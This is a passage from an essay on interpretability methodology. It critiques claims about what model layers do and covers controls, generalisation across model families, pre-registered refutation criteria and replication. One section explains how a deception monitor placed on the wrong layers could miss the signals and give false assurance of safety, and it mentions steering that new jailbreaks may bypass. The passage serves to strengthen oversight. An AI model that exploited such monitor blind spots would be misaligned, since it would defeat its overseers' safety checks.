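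| Test several families and sizes | Mistaking a property of one family for a rule | General claims |
| Say in advance what would refute the claim | Reinterpreting every result as support | General claims and safety arguments |

Papers can state which sense of "role" they mean without running extra experiments, yet many leave it unclear. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) used language models, with some human checking, to compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. Of the claims they could score, 53.5 percent were worded in a way that allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supports.

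Joshi and colleagues stress that this reflects loose conventions, not false findings. The figure also depends on how a few verbs are read. Their coding rules put "encodes" in the strongest category of claim, but their checklist for authors gives it as an example of the weakest. An automated rerun with the same language model found a gap in only 41.9 percent of claims. Authors could avoid much of the ambiguity in these verbs by writing "readable at layer 12" or "the output depends on layer 12".

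A single average can misrepresent the relative depth at which a probe succeeds. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) uses a center of mass, which resembles the center of gravity in the work on BERT but weights each layer by its probe accuracy, and rescales it so that the first layer is at 0 and the last at 1. But accuracy at the level of guessing also counts toward this average. Suppose a probe for a yes-or-no question scores 50 percent in the first 12 layers of a 24-layer model and 100 percent in the last 12. The center of mass is 0.59, close to the middle, although the first half contains nothing the probe can use. Subtracting the 50 percent expected from guessing moves it to 0.76. A paper should therefore plot the score for every layer and list all the layers whose scores are not statistically distinguishable from the best one.

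The right control depends on the method. A probe can be compared with one trained on random labels, an ablation with the removal of an equal number of random components, and a circuit with a random circuit, as in *MIB*. Changing the prompts can be as simple as removing a suspicious pattern. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), a replication study of how models handle facts and false statements, rewrote prompts that had always repeated the same text in the same way. It also tested Llama 3.1 8B.

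Probes alone can support a claim that information is readable, but they often find information that has no effect on the output, so a claim that the model uses the information must be tested with an intervention. A claim that a layer is unimportant also needs an intervention, because layers with very low cosine scores have turned out to be essential.

The best argument for stating in advance what would refute a claim comes from *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which ran thousands of defensible analyses of the same model on the same task. The analyses attributed the behavior to early layers in 47.9 percent of cases, to late layers in 43.6 percent and to middle layers in 8.5 percent. These shares imply that two analyses picked at random would name different parts of the network about 57 percent of the time. Someone who already believed that early layers were responsible could have found many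 analyses that agreed, and so could someone who believed it was late layers. The study set a threshold beforehand, under which it would reject the evidence if the conclusions, including the circuit's size, differed in more than 20 percent of pairs. They differed in 73 percent.

Vague words also make a claim hard to refute. Researchers have called the same site in GPT-2 XL both "early" and "middle". A testable version of the rule about facts would specify a range of relative depths, such as 0.15 to 0.5, and how many exceptions would refute it.

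### Similar sizes, different families

Testing several sizes of one family can't replace testing several families. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, compared ten models from the Llama and Qwen2.5 families, including a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. They measured how far the distances between token vectors depart from distances in a tree. Four points can form two pairs in three ways, and each way gives a sum of two distances. In a tree, the two largest sums, $s_2$ and $s_3$, are equal. The measure is

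$$\delta_{\mathrm{rel}} = \frac{s_3 - s_2}{2D}$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between any two tokens. A value of 0 means a perfect tree.

At the last layer, the medians of the six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.429 in Llama 3 8B Instruct to 0.633 in Qwen2.5 Math 7B. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters changed the median by only −0.029 in the base Qwen2.5 models and +0.035 in the mathematics models. Specialized training explains part of the gap between families, but the two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, still differed by 0.13 to 0.20 on each of the four sets of prompts. The pattern across depth was more consistent. Values were usually close to 1 in the middle layers, and they were lower at the last layer in every model and set of prompts.

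With ordinary straight-line distances, the published formula can't give a score above about 0.29, the value for the corners of a square, so values near 1 must come from some other calculation. If Yang and colleagues used the same calculation for every model, the families do differ in some way, but it is unclear whether they differ in resemblance to a tree.

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of multilingual text tasks, the best depth for reading features from a model was around 70 percent in Qwen3 and near 50 percent in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. The paper recommends 60 percent, the average, for all of them. That may be a sensible default, but the best features are not at that depth in any of the three families.

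Even consistent results from several families leave a lot of uncertainty. If a rule holds in all $n$ families tested, the highest failure rate that the data don't exclude at the usual 95 percent level is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For five families this is 45 percent. The calculation assumes a random sample of families, so the real uncertainty is larger. A model built from Qwen's weights also shouldn't count as a separate family just because it has a different name.

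### More evidence where more depends on it

A researcher who uses a rule only to decide which layers to test first can accept weak evidence for it, because the tests will reveal a mistake. Suppose a model has 32 layers, the rule picks out 8 of them, and each layer can be tested reliably. Even if the rule is right only half the time, testing those 8 first, and the other 24 only if the first 8 yield nothing, takes 20 tests on average instead of 32.

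A safety argument often lacks this protection. For example, a developer might monitor layers 20 to 25 for signs of deception and argue that the model is safe because the monitor has found none. If the signs are actually in layer 12, the monitor will miss them, and the developer will mistake the lack of detections for evidence of safety.

Such an argument needs evidence from the model in question, since results from other families can only suggest which layers to try. The developer should test whether the monitor reacts to known cases of deception, including kinds that weren't used to choose the layers. Joshi and colleagues similarly note that a change to activations that makes a model refuse harmful requests in a test may not do so for a new kind of jailbreak. A monitor can work without an intervention, but an argument that removing a layer has removed a dangerous ability needs evidence from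 an intervention, along with a check that other layers aren't now producing that ability.

### Three phases in 23 traces

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers by Qwen3 0.6B, a 28-layer model. For each answer, they found the first wrong token and an alternative that would have corrected it. They then used an attribution method to trace the difference between the two tokens' logits back through the network.

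At each layer, they split the last token's share of this difference into contributions from the first token of the text, contributions from other tokens, and a remainder they call self-bias. They did this for 23 failures in following instructions, coding and mathematics, none of which a simpler analysis of the input tokens had explained.

Tan and colleagues report that early layers establish a bias, middle layers integrate context, and late layers amplify the bias. They call this three-phase pattern their most robust structural finding and recommend that attempts to correct such failures focus on the last six to eight layers.

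The numbers support one clear transition, between the early and middle layers. With the first token's contribution excluded, self-bias made up about 73 percent of the total up to layer 8 and 49 to 51 percent in both the middle and late layers. Context therefore matters hardly more in the middle layers than in the late ones. The main evidence for a separate late phase is that the first token's contribution relative to the rest rose from about 0.15 in the early layers to 0.27–0.36 in the late ones.

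The method may exaggerate even the first transition. Self-bias is what remains after subtracting the connections to other tokens, and the researchers had already discarded weak connections. The quantity they traced averaged 0.66 at the input and 18.85 at the last layer, so a fixed cutoff may have removed proportionally more in the early layers. This growth also makes the largest changes likely to occur near the end, which weakens the case for intervening there.

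A claim that this evidence supports would read: "In 23 selected failures of Qwen3 0.6B, one attribution method assigned a larger share to self-bias in layers up to 8 than in later layers." A general claim about three phases would need several further tests:

1. Analyze correct answers too, since the phases might be specific to failures.
2. Repeat the analysis with other cutoffs, other layer boundaries and an untrained copy of the network.
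3. Stop the last token from attending to other tokens in the early, middle or late layers. If the middle layers integrate context, blocking attention there should do the most harm.
4. Look for the phases in larger Qwen3 models and in other families. The researchers traced the same failures in models of up to 8 billion parameters, but they report changes in the size and direction of the contributions, not whether the phases recurred.
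5. Use models with several released seeds, such as Pythia, to see whether the boundaries move between training runs.
6. Fix the boundaries by relative depth beforehand, and drop the claim if, for example, context fails to peak in the middle third in two of five families.

### Has anyone counted the replications?

Nobody appears to have systematically counted how often claims about layer roles replicate. Joshi and colleagues recorded whether they could find replications of the claims in the 50 papers they sampled, but they don't report a replication rate, and their sample covers interpretability in general.

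In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rerun 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by other AI agents and 10 by humans. More than 90 percent failed at least one reproducibility check. Many of the failures were technical, such as missing software packages or mismatched array sizes, and one failure in three runs was enough to fail a check, so the figure doesn't measure how often scientific claims replicate. The procedure also tests whether a finding holds in a new model, so researchers could adapt it for claims about layers.

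It is hard to count how many claims hold up, partly because studies measure different things. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) notes that some use probes, while others compare layers' vectors or treat several layers as a block, and that researchers have rarely combined these kinds of evidence across model families under one protocol. A useful count would start from a list of claims fixed in advance, specifying for each what "role" means, its reference class and what would count as failure. It would also need new experiments, because a tally of published papers could overstate or understate the failures. Journals may prefer surprising failures, and researchers may not bother to write up failed replications.
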